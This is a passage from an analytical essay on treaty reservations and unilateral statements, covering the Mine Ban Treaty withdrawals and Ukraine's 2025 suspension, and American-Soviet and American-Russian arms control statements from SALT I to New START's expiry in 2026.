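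None of the drafts deals with France's self-defence exception or its clause on states that contest the declaration. OPANAL's list of de facto reservations also omits both, although they arguably weaken the Article 3 promise more than anything the United States declared. Members may have preferred not to test that clause.

OPANAL reported in June 2025 that, in their replies, all four governments said their declarations remained valid and they did not plan to update or withdraw them. There is no public record of a withdrawal since. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly recognised, without a vote, the zone members' legitimate interest in "full and unequivocal" assurances. The nuclear powers could let that wording pass because it did not oblige them to change anything.

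The Geneva Protocol campaign did better, with eighteen states fully withdrawing their reservations. Most of them lost little, because they had already given up the weapons their reservations allowed them to use, or were about to. Britain, France, Russia and the United States still have nuclear weapons and plan for wars in which an enemy has a nuclear-armed ally, so they have a reason to keep their exceptions.

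OPANAL now recommends legal studies, informal talks and considering "advisory or jurisdictional mechanisms", which could include asking the International Court of Justice for an opinion. The opinion would not bind the four governments. If the Court called the British statement a reservation, Britain would have to decide whether to keep its promise without the exception or say openly that it no longer accepts Protocol II.

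## The Mine Ban Treaty: declarations, suspension and withdrawal where reservations are barred

The nuclear powers attached their declarations to the Tlatelolco protocol when they joined it. Six members of the Mine Ban Treaty, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, joined without exempting themselves and decided they needed the weapon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew. Ukraine could not leave during a war, so it announced a suspension, which the other members rejected. The treaty's rule against leaving in wartime probably mattered more to these decisions than its ban on reservations, which probably did not cause them, because all six governments wanted the prohibited weapon itself.

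### A ban without exceptions

Article 1 forbids members to make, obtain, keep, transfer or lay anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, though they can request an extension for clearance. Article 3 lets them keep a few mines for training in detection and clearance. Under Article 19, "The Articles of this Convention shall not be subject to reservations." Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Mine Ban Treaty has no annexes, so the ban on reservations covers the whole text.

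The International Campaign to Ban Landmines called for a treaty with no exceptions, no reservations and no loopholes because earlier talks had produced a weaker agreement. Those talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, needed every state's consent and ended in 1996 with modest limits on mines, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. The campaign argued that a mine that an army lays lawfully, under an exception for a threatened border, stays in the ground after the war and injures whoever steps on it. Human Rights Watch (2025) still makes this case, calling the mines "inherently indiscriminate".

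The governments that sponsored the treaty could agree to bar reservations because they had decided to go ahead without the countries that used mines most, and so did not need to offer exemptions to win them over. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited other governments to conclude a ban by the end of 1997. Austria already had a draft, and a "core group" of friendly states formed to support the process (United Nations, 2010). The United States sought exceptions, above all for its mines in Korea, and stayed out when the other negotiators refused them.

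### Allies that lay mines

Many members expected to fight beside American forces, which the treaty does not bind. Article 1 also forbids members "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what it prohibits, and it does not define "assist". Canada signed and ratified on 3 December 1997 with an understanding that "mere participation" in joint operations with a non-member that uses mines would not, "by itself", be assistance. Britain, the Czech Republic and Poland later made almost the same declaration, and so did Serbia and Montenegro, according to the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*. Australia made a longer one.

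Canada's understanding is a genuine interpretation. If a Canadian battalion serves in a coalition and American engineers lay mines in the next sector, it is reasonable to hold that the Canadians have not assisted them merely by being there. If Canadian trucks delivered the mines, the understanding would no longer protect Canada, because it is limited by the words "mere" and "by itself". The British, Czech and Polish versions are a little riskier because they also cover participation in planning, and a staff officer who plans an advance around an ally's minefield has done more than be present. They still keep the words "by itself", so a court could find assistance on the facts, but the Serbian text drops that qualification.

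Australia's declaration goes beyond interpretation on at least one point. It limits "assist" to "actual and direct physical participation" and excludes indirect support, such as providing security for a non-member's soldiers while they carry out the prohibited activity. But Article 1 forbids assistance "in any way", and guarding soldiers while they lay mines assists them in any ordinary sense of the word. That part of the declaration is best read as a disguised reservation, which Article 19 makes invalid. Members must also clear mined areas under their "jurisdiction or control". Australia declared that this does not include foreign territory its forces temporarily occupy, which is doubtful because an occupying army normally controls the ground it holds.

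Australian practice was stricter than the declaration. In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Australia told the United States that it would not help plan or carry out mine use in joint operations and would reject any order to use mines, according to Landmine Monitor, the campaign's research project. Zimbabwe made no declaration, but its implementing law, the *Anti-Personnel Mines (Prohibition) Act* (ZimLII), gives a defence to people who join operations with a non-member's forces without actively participating in the prohibited activity. When many of the same governments banned cluster munitions in 2008, they included an article in the treaty itself that allows military cooperation with non-members.

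No party appears to have objected to any of the declarations on assistance. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* lists no objections, but this is weak evidence because it also omits the well-documented objections to Ukraine's suspension. The United Nations record lists none either. If no party objected, the likely reason is that the declarations left each member's own renunciation of mines intact.

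### Five neighbours of Russia leave

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. The dates in the table come from the United Nations record.

| State | Ratified or acceded | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 12 May 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
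| Latvia | 1 July 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 12 May 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 9 January 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 27 December 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls the withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lebanon's accession in May 2026 brought the treaty's membership back to 162.

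Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty lets a member, "in exercising its national sovereignty", withdraw on six months' notice. The member must explain its reasons in full to the other members, the depositary and the UN Security Council. Unlike a state leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention, it does not have to claim a threat to its supreme interests.

Lithuania explained in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025) that it wanted anti-personnel mines to slow an invasion, reinforce lines of physical barriers and put psychological pressure on enemy troops. It noted that Ukraine's membership of the treaty had not stopped Russia from mining Ukrainian land. It promised to fence, mark and monitor its own minefields, record their locations, and start clearing them as soon as active hostilities ended. Lithuania also remained bound by the 1996 protocol on mines, which restricts anti-personnel mines without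 banning them. Babaiev (2025), citing Reuters, reported in *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from Ottawa landmine ban* that Lithuania and Finland planned to start producing mines in 2026.

Under Article 20(3), a withdrawing state that is "engaged in an armed conflict" when the six-month notice period ends remains a party until the conflict is over. The drafters wanted to stop governments from abandoning the ban during a war. The condition also gives a government that fears attack a reason to withdraw early. If Russia had attacked Estonia before its withdrawal took effect, Estonia would have had to fight the war under the ban. Lithuania did not mention this in its notice, but Ukraine's difficulties would have made it clear to all five governments.

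At least 22 members voiced deep concern about the withdrawals, according to Human Rights Watch. At their meeting in Geneva from 1 to 5 December 2025, the members "noted with regret" that the five states had decided to leave. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) also records that the five were exercising their sovereignty under Article 20, and nobody disputed their right to withdraw.

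### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine first moved towards withdrawal. In June 2025 its foreign ministry said the treaty limited the country's ability to defend itself while Russia, a non-member, used mines freely (Petrenko 2025, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*). But under Article 20(3), withdrawal would not take effect until the war ended. In July the parliament voted to suspend the treaty until Russia's armed aggression had completely stopped. Of the 334 members present, 299 voted in favour, and no party opposed the law, according to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention*.

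Ukraine's one-sentence notice to the depositary, in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), announces a suspension "as of July 17, 2025", the day before Ukraine sent it. The notice cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties without naming an article, but the Ukrainian law invokes Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances.

Ukraine had qualified its obligations before. In 2016 it told the depositary that it could not guarantee the treaty's application in territory Russia occupied, and in 2018 it made a narrower statement about its duty to clear mines there. Both statements concerned land that Ukraine did not control and could not clear, whereas in its 2025 notice it claimed the freedom to use mines wherever it chose. The Dutch Treaty Database lists all three as reservations, though none could be valid because Ukraine had already ratified the treaty in 2005.

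Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows a party to suspend a treaty only if circumstances that were an essential basis of its consent have changed, the change radically transforms the obligations it still has to perform, and the parties did not foresee it. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at Geneva, considered whether Ukraine could meet this test in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He saw a limited possibility that it could. Ukraine's consent may have rested on an assumption that it would not have to fight, at a disadvantage, a non-member that uses mines, and a foreseeable change rules out the plea only if the parties actually foresaw it. But no international tribunal has accepted a plea of changed circumstances since the Vienna Convention came into force.

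Ukraine probably cannot justify its suspension under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promised never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", and under Article 20(3) a member that tries to withdraw during a war must wait until the conflict ends, so the drafters did foresee Ukraine's situation. Ukraine also knew when it ratified that Russia was not a member. Human Rights Watch goes further and argues that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict at all.

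Ukraine's other possible arguments are no stronger. It cannot rely on a Russian breach, because Russia never joined the treaty. Kolb accepts that a right to withdraw implies a right to take the milder step of suspending, but points out that a suspension based on the withdrawal clause must also meet that clause's conditions, and would therefore start only when the war ended.

Ten governments responded formally. Belgium, Austria and Switzerland sent objections to the depositary on 17 October 2025, Norway on 20 October and Colombia on 4 December. Ireland objected directly to Ukraine. France and New Zealand sent communications, and Australia and Britain issued a statement. The members' report does not label any of these an objection, although Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* counts New Zealand among the formal objectors. The October dates probably reflect Article 65 of the Vienna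 Convention, which normally gives other parties at least three months to object to a suspension. The United Nations had circulated Ukraine's notice on 21 July. Once any party objects, the two sides must look for a peaceful settlement, so Ukraine could not treat the silence of more than 150 members as consent.

The members at the December meeting affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" or of its obligations. They called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to keep working within the treaty, and invited it to a continuing dialogue. They also listed Ukraine, with Greece, as in breach of the duty to destroy stockpiles, so Ukraine already had mines it should have destroyed years earlier. The decision settled the legal position as far as the members could, but Ukraine did not change its conduct. Mine Action Review (2026) still called on Ukraine to stop all use of anti-personnel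 mines, and noted that Ukraine had not submitted a notice of withdrawal as of August 2026.

### Whether the ban on reservations drove members out

Supporters of Article 19 can point out that it kept the rule the same for everyone. A government that wanted mines had to give up its membership and explain itself publicly, and the other members could respond. The reservations to the Geneva Protocol gave states a lawful reason to keep gas. If Finland had joined in 2012 with a reservation allowing mines against an invader, it would have had a similar reason to keep the roughly one million mines it later destroyed.

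Critics can answer that Article 19 left threatened members to choose between accepting the whole treaty and leaving it. Lithuania wanted mines to defend its own territory and promised to fence, record and clear them. A clause allowing this might have kept Lithuania bound by the bans on exporting mines and on helping others use them. Ukraine asked for less, a suspension that would end with the war. On this view, the treaty lost five members and part of its authority over a sixth because it offered no lesser option, such as the temporary deferrals some other treaties allow.

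The critics' argument has two weaknesses. First, the five governments wanted to produce, stockpile and use anti-personnel mines, which the treaty's core obligations prohibit. A reservation allowing this would have been incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose even without Article 19. Second, a reservation could not have helped a state whose security worsened after it joined. Estonia would have had to make one in 2004, when it joined both the treaty and NATO, because a single objection would have blocked a later one.

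The critics have a stronger case on withdrawal. Ukraine suspended the treaty unlawfully because Article 20(3) prevented it from withdrawing lawfully, and the five other states had reason to leave before the same rule could apply to them. Kolb also raises the possibility that states will hesitate to join treaties with such a rule. Lebanon joined without a reservation even though its neighbour Israel is not a member, but a single accession is only weak evidence against Kolb's concern. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty, and Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium* notes that it signalled its continued commitment. This suggests that the five left more because of how they judged the threat and the value of mines than because of the treaty's text.

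Government papers from 2024 and 2025 would be the best evidence of whether the ban on reservations led states to withdraw. If Finnish or Lithuanian officials looked for a way to keep part of the treaty and gave up only because Article 19 ruled it out, the critics are right. If they never considered a partial exemption, or rejected it as too narrow, the ban made little difference. The five governments' later conduct will also be evidence. Laying mines only on its own territory in wartime, refusing to export them and still reporting its stocks to the members would suggest that a state had wanted a limited exemption, while selling mines abroad or laying them in peacetime would suggest that it had wanted to be free of the treaty. A comparison with a similar weapons ban that allowed limited exemptions would help show whether threatened members used them and stayed, or used them for a while and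 then left anyway.

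## Unilateral statements attached to American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties

A treaty between two states ends when either one leaves, and neither can join on terms that the other rejects, so a reservation in the usual sense is impossible. American, Soviet and Russian negotiators instead recorded their disagreements in unilateral statements, which set out positions that the other side had not accepted. These statements seldom changed the other side's conduct. They were more useful for announcing what a government itself intended to do, and they did the most harm when officials presented them to the Senate as safeguards.

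### A reservation to a bilateral treaty is an offer

Suppose A and B are the only parties to a treaty that caps each at 100 launchers, and A announces after signing that it will keep 20 more for coastal defence. In a treaty with many parties, A would still be a party if B accepted this and C objected. With only two parties, there is no treaty if B refuses, and if B agrees, they have negotiated a different cap.

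Under guideline 1.6.1 of the Guide to Practice, in the Centre for International Law text, a statement is not a reservation if a state makes it after initialling or signing a bilateral treaty, but before the treaty enters into force, to seek "a modification of the provisions of the treaty" from the other party. The state making the statement therefore can't rely on the rule that twelve months' silence amounts to acceptance. Two governments usually bring a treaty into force by exchanging instruments of ratification, and the other party can decline to make the exchange.

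Guideline 1.6.2 of the International Law Commission's Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties allows interpretive declarations in bilateral treaties. However, a state that makes its consent depend on its own interpretation is in effect making a new offer, which the other party can accept or reject. Henry Cabot Lodge described Senate reservations as a later stage of negotiation. His description is accurate for a bilateral treaty, though it fit the Chemical Weapons Convention badly.

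### Three grades of agreement in 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began with a disagreement about what to limit. Nazarkin (2021) recalls that the United States mainly wanted limits on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads. The Soviet Union was already building one around Moscow and at first held that defence was moral and offence immoral. The two sides compromised by negotiating on both defensive and offensive weapons. In a June 1972 briefing quoted by the National Security Archive, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress that limiting defences reduces the incentive to keep deploying the missiles meant to overcome them. Most of the later unilateral statements concern this link between defensive and offensive limits.

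Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) for five years and capped submarine-launched missiles. Three kinds of supplementary statement accompanied the agreements, and NTI's *SALT I* reproduces all three for the Interim Agreement.

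| Form | How it came about | Example from the Interim Agreement | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed statement | The heads of both delegations initialled a joint text | Modernisation will not "significantly" enlarge missile silos | An agreed reading, binding on both |
| Common understanding | One delegation stated a reading and the other confirmed it | "Significantly" means by more than 10–15 per cent | The same, if the confirmation was clear |
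| Unilateral statement | One delegation stated a position and the other rejected it or said nothing | The American definition of a heavy missile | Binds neither side |

The first two forms satisfy guideline 1.6.3, but the third does not. Under that guideline, an interpretation that the other party accepts becomes an authentic interpretation of the treaty. Yet the State Department sent the ABM Treaty's agreed interpretations to the President in the same enclosure as "certain noteworthy unilateral statements", which made the two easy to confuse.

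Even a confirmed figure could be ambiguous. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) noted that the silo understanding did not specify whether the 15 per cent applied to depth, diameter or both. A silo 15 per cent wider holds about 32 per cent more, and one that is also 15 per cent deeper holds about 52 per cent more. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, told senators that the record allowed an increase in only one dimension.

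The common understanding on ABM test ranges was weaker still. The American delegation named one Soviet range, Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. According to FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the Soviet delegation answered that the two sides had a common understanding of what test ranges were and each could identify the other's by its own means. It did not confirm the list. In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed a new ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula. When the United States asked about it, the Soviet Union replied that a range had existed there in 1972. The two governments later agreed in the Standing Consultative Commission, their private body for compliance questions, that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan were the only Soviet ranges.

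### The heavy missile and the SS-19

Article II of the Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but did not define "light" or "heavy". The United States was worried about the Soviet SS-9, a very large missile that could carry several warheads. American negotiators proposed a dividing line of about 70 cubic metres, roughly the volume of the SS-11, the largest light missile on either side. According to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), the Soviet delegation answered that no definition was needed because both sides knew which missiles were heavy.

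The Soviet side had a better reason for refusing to define a heavy ICBM. Its advisers had told the Americans informally that a larger missile with several independently aimed warheads would go into the SS-11 silos. The definition was still unsettled on 19 May, a week before the signing, when Kissinger (1972) told Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, that Moscow had listed it among the issues holding up agreement and that Nixon wanted to finish by 24 May. Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, agreed to put the American position on record unilaterally. On the day of the signing, his delegation announced that the United States would consider any ICBM "significantly greater" in volume than the largest existing light one to be heavy. The delegation proceeded on the premise that the Soviet side "will give due account to this consideration".

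Kissinger soon used the statement to defend the agreement against Senator Henry Jackson, who was attacking it for preserving a large Soviet advantage in payload, the weight that missiles can carry. In *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, he suggested replying that the Soviets were "on notice by our unilateral statement" that a much larger successor to the SS-11 could endanger the agreement. In June he warned publicly that a Soviet challenge to figures about which the United States had left no doubt would threaten the whole new relationship.

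The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19 in April 1973 and began deploying it in 1974. It had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, against 69 for the SS-11 it replaced. In early 1975 the United States raised the SS-19 in the Standing Consultative Commission as inconsistent with its statement, which was meant to prevent such a missile, and soon moved the discussion to the negotiations on SALT II, a second agreement. In a report printed with the record of a 1979 U.S. Senate hearing, the State Department concluded that the SS-19's size was not a violation. SALT II, which the two governments signed that year, defined light and heavy missiles by launch weight and throw-weight, with the SS-19 as the upper limit for a light missile.

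The agreed silo limit was more effective. Sidney Graybeal, a former American member of the Commission, told the senators that it kept the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos, as the negotiators had intended, and that nobody "should have dreamed" it would keep out the SS-19. The comparison favours agreed text over unilateral statements, but less strongly than it first appears, since the Soviet Union accepted the silo limit partly because the SS-19 would fit under it. A government tends to agree to the limits that restrict it least, and unilateral statements are left to cover those it has already decided to break.

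Kissinger could also argue that the statement had done no harm, since without the agreement the Soviet Union could have built larger missiles and larger silos too. But the assurances of June 1972 later caused problems. A list of alleged Soviet violations in CIA files begins with the SS-19, and critics of SALT II cited the missile as evidence that Moscow could not be trusted. Smith rejected this argument in his memoir, which the arms control analyst Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Unilateral Statements* (2010). Smith blamed "ungrounded U.S. expectations", since the Soviet delegation had repeatedly refused the definition and Brezhnev had told Nixon after the signing that modernisation would continue.

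### When a unilateral statement is useful

At the same hearing Robert Buchheim, also of the Commission, called unilateral statements useful for conveying American intentions, but warned senators never to deceive themselves that such statements bound the Soviet Union. This alarmed Senator John Glenn, because administration officials had testified that the Soviets had acquiesced by their silence in several American statements on SALT II. "Silence does not mean agreement," Graybeal answered. He thought staying silent left a party the most freedom later.

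The statements of 1972 support his view, with one possible exception. The American delegation gave up on banning mobile ICBMs and declared that deploying them would be "inconsistent with the objectives" of the Interim Agreement. The Soviet Union tested a mobile ICBM, the SS-16. Graybeal said only that the American statement "may or may not have had an effect" on whether it was deployed, and a trade magazine reported claims at the time that 40 were already in place.

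One American statement helped the Soviet Union. The ABM Treaty barred testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", and in April 1972 the United States listed what it would count as such testing, exempting radars used for range safety or for measuring test flights. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw signs that a radar from the Soviet SA-5 air-defence system was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. When the United States complained, the Soviet Union replied that the treaty did not limit radars used for range safety or for measuring test flights. The tracking stopped soon afterwards, but Graybeal thought the statement "may have hurt us". Buchheim noticed that Soviet officials defending their conduct described it in terms that fitted the American statements without ever citing them, so they had evidently read the statements and looked for the parts that suited them.

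On 17 May 1972 the Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, declared that the United States and its NATO allies could together have 50 modern missile submarines, of which 41 were American. If the allies built more than the remaining nine, he said, the Soviet Union would be entitled to a matching increase. Smith rejected the claim on 24 May, and again on 26 May when Semenov repeated it. In 1978 intelligence sources reported that the Soviet Union had 64 submarines at sea, two over its limit. The Carter administration explained that the extra boats had not begun sea trials, so the dispute concerned the agreed counting rules rather than Semenov's claim.

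Senator Jacob Javits suggested a better use for unilateral statements. The United States intended to share nuclear information with its European allies despite SALT II, and could say so before the Soviet Union ratified the treaty. If the Soviet Union then ratified, it could hardly complain afterwards. Graybeal and Buchheim agreed. Such a statement concerns the speaker's own future conduct, and the other side can still decline to ratify. It doesn't make forbidden conduct lawful, but where the treaty text is ambiguous, it makes a later charge of bad faith hard to sustain.

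### Five years to limit offensive missiles

On 9 May 1972 Smith stated that if the two sides did not achieve "more complete" limits on offensive arms within five years, American supreme interests could be in jeopardy, and that this would be a basis for withdrawing from the ABM Treaty. The treaty already let each party judge when extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, so Smith was giving the Soviet Union advance notice of how the United States might use an existing right.

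In 1972 the United States warned the Soviet Union that it might withdraw from the ABM Treaty if they did not agree on more complete limits on strategic offensive arms within five years. That period ended in 1977 without an agreement. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, but the Senate never approved it. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty anyway, which left the warning with little force. When President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, he cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states. By then the two countries had cut their offensive arsenals substantially, so the United States could no longer cite the concern it had raised in 1972.

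American negotiators learned from the heavy-missile dispute. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II's agreed statements and common understandings, as the FAS text notes, whereas heads of delegation had initialled those of 1972. The negotiators also addressed several disputes from the Commission in the new treaty. One common understanding barred silo shelters that impede verification, after Soviet complaints about the covers that American crews used against bad weather.

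### Reinterpreting the ABM Treaty

Agreed text does not protect a treaty from later reinterpretation by one party. In 1983 President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, which included research on lasers and other weapons in space. Article V of the ABM Treaty forbade the parties to develop, test or deploy space-based ABM systems or components. In October 1985 the administration announced that the ban did not cover technologies unknown in 1972.

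The administration's "broad" interpretation, developed by Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, relied on Agreed Statement D, which deals with future ABM systems "based on other physical principles" than those of interceptors, launchers and radars. If such systems appeared, "specific limitations" on them would be subject to discussion and agreement. Sofaer argued that this statement would have been unnecessary if the treaty already covered new technologies. Because it referred to limits not yet agreed, he concluded that developing and testing a space laser was lawful until the two sides decided otherwise.

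The opening words of Agreed Statement D better support the narrow reading. Its stated aim is to ensure fulfilment of the obligation not to deploy ABM systems "except as provided in Article III", the article on the permitted fixed sites. It therefore filled a gap in Article III, which described those sites in terms of interceptors and radars, and did not affect the separate ban in Article V on space-based ABM systems and components. The Nixon administration had also explained the treaty to the Senate this way. Sofaer replied that the Soviet negotiators had never clearly accepted the narrow reading, but by 1985 the Soviet government was insisting on it.

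The broad interpretation was itself a unilateral statement, made thirteen years after the treaty, and it could not become an authentic interpretation without Soviet acceptance. The ordinary procedure for agreeing on interpretations was still working. In June 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported, the Standing Consultative Commission had produced a signed common understanding related to the ABM Treaty. The administration soon said that it would keep its programme within the narrow reading, while maintaining that the broad one was correct. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and rejected the broad reading in 1987, and Congress withheld money for tests that would have depended on it. A reference article, *SALT Treaties*, calls the attempt "ill-conceived" and notes that the government later repudiated it, which the Clinton administration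 did in 1993.

### The Senate's interpretation condition

In May 1988, the Senate consented to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of ground-launched missiles. The Senate's first condition required the United States to interpret the treaty as the President and the Senate both understood it at the time of consent. That understanding was to be based first on the text of the treaty and the Senate's resolution, and second on what the President's representatives had authoritatively told the Senate about the text's meaning. The United States could adopt a different interpretation only if the Senate consented to a new treaty or protocol, or if a statute was enacted.

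Reagan ratified the INF Treaty but objected that a Senate condition could not alter the constitutional division of powers. In 1997 the Senate affirmed in condition 24 of its resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention that the same principles of treaty interpretation apply "to all treaties".

The argument for the condition is that senators consent to a treaty with a particular meaning, and an executive that can later give it another meaning can in effect amend the treaty alone. The condition also gives the other party some assurance that a new President will not claim the text permits something previously thought forbidden. But the other party took no part in the Senate hearings. If officials assured senators that a disputed word meant one thing, and the Soviet Union had understood another, the President would be held at home to a reading that bound the Soviet Union no more than the heavy-missile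 statement did. Officials can address this problem by telling the Senate plainly which points the other side has accepted, as the State Department eventually did over the SS-19.

The condition also leaves a President free to withdraw from a treaty. Bush did not ask the Senate before withdrawing the United States from the ABM Treaty, effective 13 June 2002. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, and a federal court dismissed the case.

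### START I and START II

After 1985 the Soviet Union became the side that tied offensive limits to missile defence. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in July 1991. It cut each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. In June 1991, before the signing, the Soviet delegation stated that START could be effective only while both sides complied with the ABM Treaty. It said that an American withdrawal from that treaty, or a serious breach of it, would be among the extraordinary events justifying withdrawal from START. The American delegation answered that it could not restrict the Soviet right to withdraw, but that the Soviet claim had no legal or military foundation.

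The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty eleven years after the Soviet statement, but Russia stayed in START I until that treaty expired in December 2009. President Putin called the American withdrawal a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russian security. Three weeks before it took effect, he and Bush had signed a new treaty on reducing deployed warheads. Russia had shrinking forces and a weak economy, and did not wish to use the option to withdraw that the Soviet statement had preserved.

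START II, signed in January 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, including the SS-19 in its usual form, which was much closer to what the Americans had sought in 1972. The United States Senate approved the treaty in January 1996. The Russian parliament approved it only in April 2000, with conditions. Russia would not exchange instruments of ratification until the United States had approved a protocol extending the treaty's deadlines and the 1997 agreements on the ABM Treaty. Those agreements settled which former Soviet republics were parties to the ABM Treaty and how to distinguish permitted defences against shorter-range missiles from restricted ones. Under the Russian ratification law, Russia could also leave START II if the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty.

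Unlike the 1991 statement, the parliament's condition had an immediate effect, because Russia was withholding its consent until it got an answer. The condition was an offer in the sense of guideline 1.6.1. President Clinton never sent the 1997 agreements to the Senate, where Republican leaders opposed them, so the offer lapsed and START II never came into force. On 14 June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself obliged even to refrain from defeating START II's purpose. It kept SS-19s in service.

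How much the United States lost because of the condition is debatable. Many Russian legislators disliked START II, which would have taken away the multiple-warhead missiles their forces relied on, and may have welcomed a reason to let it fail. The condition was ostensibly meant to save the ABM Treaty, but it failed to do so because Bush valued missile defence more than a ban on Russian multiple-warhead missiles.

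### New START and the paired statements on missile defence

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its preamble recognised the relationship between offensive and defensive arms, and Article V(3) barred both countries from converting ICBM or submarine launchers to hold missile-defence interceptors. The treaty did not otherwise limit missile defence.

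Each government added a unilateral statement on 7 April. Russia stated that the treaty could be effective only if the United States did not build up its missile defences in quality or quantity, and that a build-up threatening Russia's nuclear forces would be an extraordinary event justifying withdrawal. The United States stated that its missile defences were not directed at Russia and that it would continue to improve and deploy them. Both were statements of intention and did not contradict each other in law, since the United States could lawfully build interceptors and Russia could decide to leave.

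In February, however, Senators Jon Kyl, John McCain and John Ensign had written to Obama's national security adviser that "even a unilateral Russian declaration" of this kind would pressure the United States to limit its defences. Krepon replied on Arms Control Wonk in March that the senators risked showing that statements with "no legal or practical effect" could frighten the country. He predicted that Washington would give the Russian statement the same "due account" that Moscow had given the American one in 1972.

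To address the worry about missile defence, the Senate required the President to include several understandings in the New START instrument of ratification. They stated that Article V(3) was the treaty's only limit on deploying missile defences, that any further limit would need an amendment, and that Russia's unilateral statement imposed no legal obligation on the United States. Two other understandings covered rail-mobile missiles and long-range non-nuclear weapons. The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, six more than the required two-thirds. The Russian parliament responded in its ratification law, which listed missile defences that greatly weakened Russia's deterrent among the grounds for withdrawal. The two governments exchanged instruments of ratification in February 2011.

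Krepon's prediction held up well. The United States increased its ground-based interceptors from 30 to 44 and opened missile-defence bases in Romania and Poland. Medvedev threatened in November 2011 to leave New START over the European plans, but Russia stayed, and in 2021 it agreed to extend the treaty for five years. The one decision that might support the senators came in 2013, when the Obama administration cancelled the advanced interceptor planned for Europe that Russia had objected to most strongly. The administration blamed delays and lack of money, and on the same day announced 14 more interceptors for Alaska, so Russian pressure is an unlikely explanation.

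When Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, he spoke at length about Western support for Ukraine and Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases. He also demanded that future talks take account of British and French nuclear forces, the subject of Semenov's rejected statement in 1972. New START allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension. Russia ended inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and then withheld its own data in response. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty also called Ukraine's suspension of that treaty invalid two years later.

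In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. He warned that American plans for missile defence, including interceptors in space, could make the arrangement unworkable. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to keep observing the limits.

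## Time-limited opt-outs in the Rome Statute and the mines protocol

Russia suspended New START and Ukraine suspended the Mine Ban Treaty, although neither treaty provided for suspension. Negotiators can instead write a temporary opt-out into a treaty, even one that bars reservations. The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court to try individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The statute lets a new member refuse the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. France and Colombia used this opt-out, and it ended on time or early. Ukraine used it in 2024 to claim an exemption that the clause probably does not give. Amended Protocol II, the 1996 protocol on mines and booby-traps, let states postpone some technical requirements for up to nine years.

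### A ban on reservations with one exception

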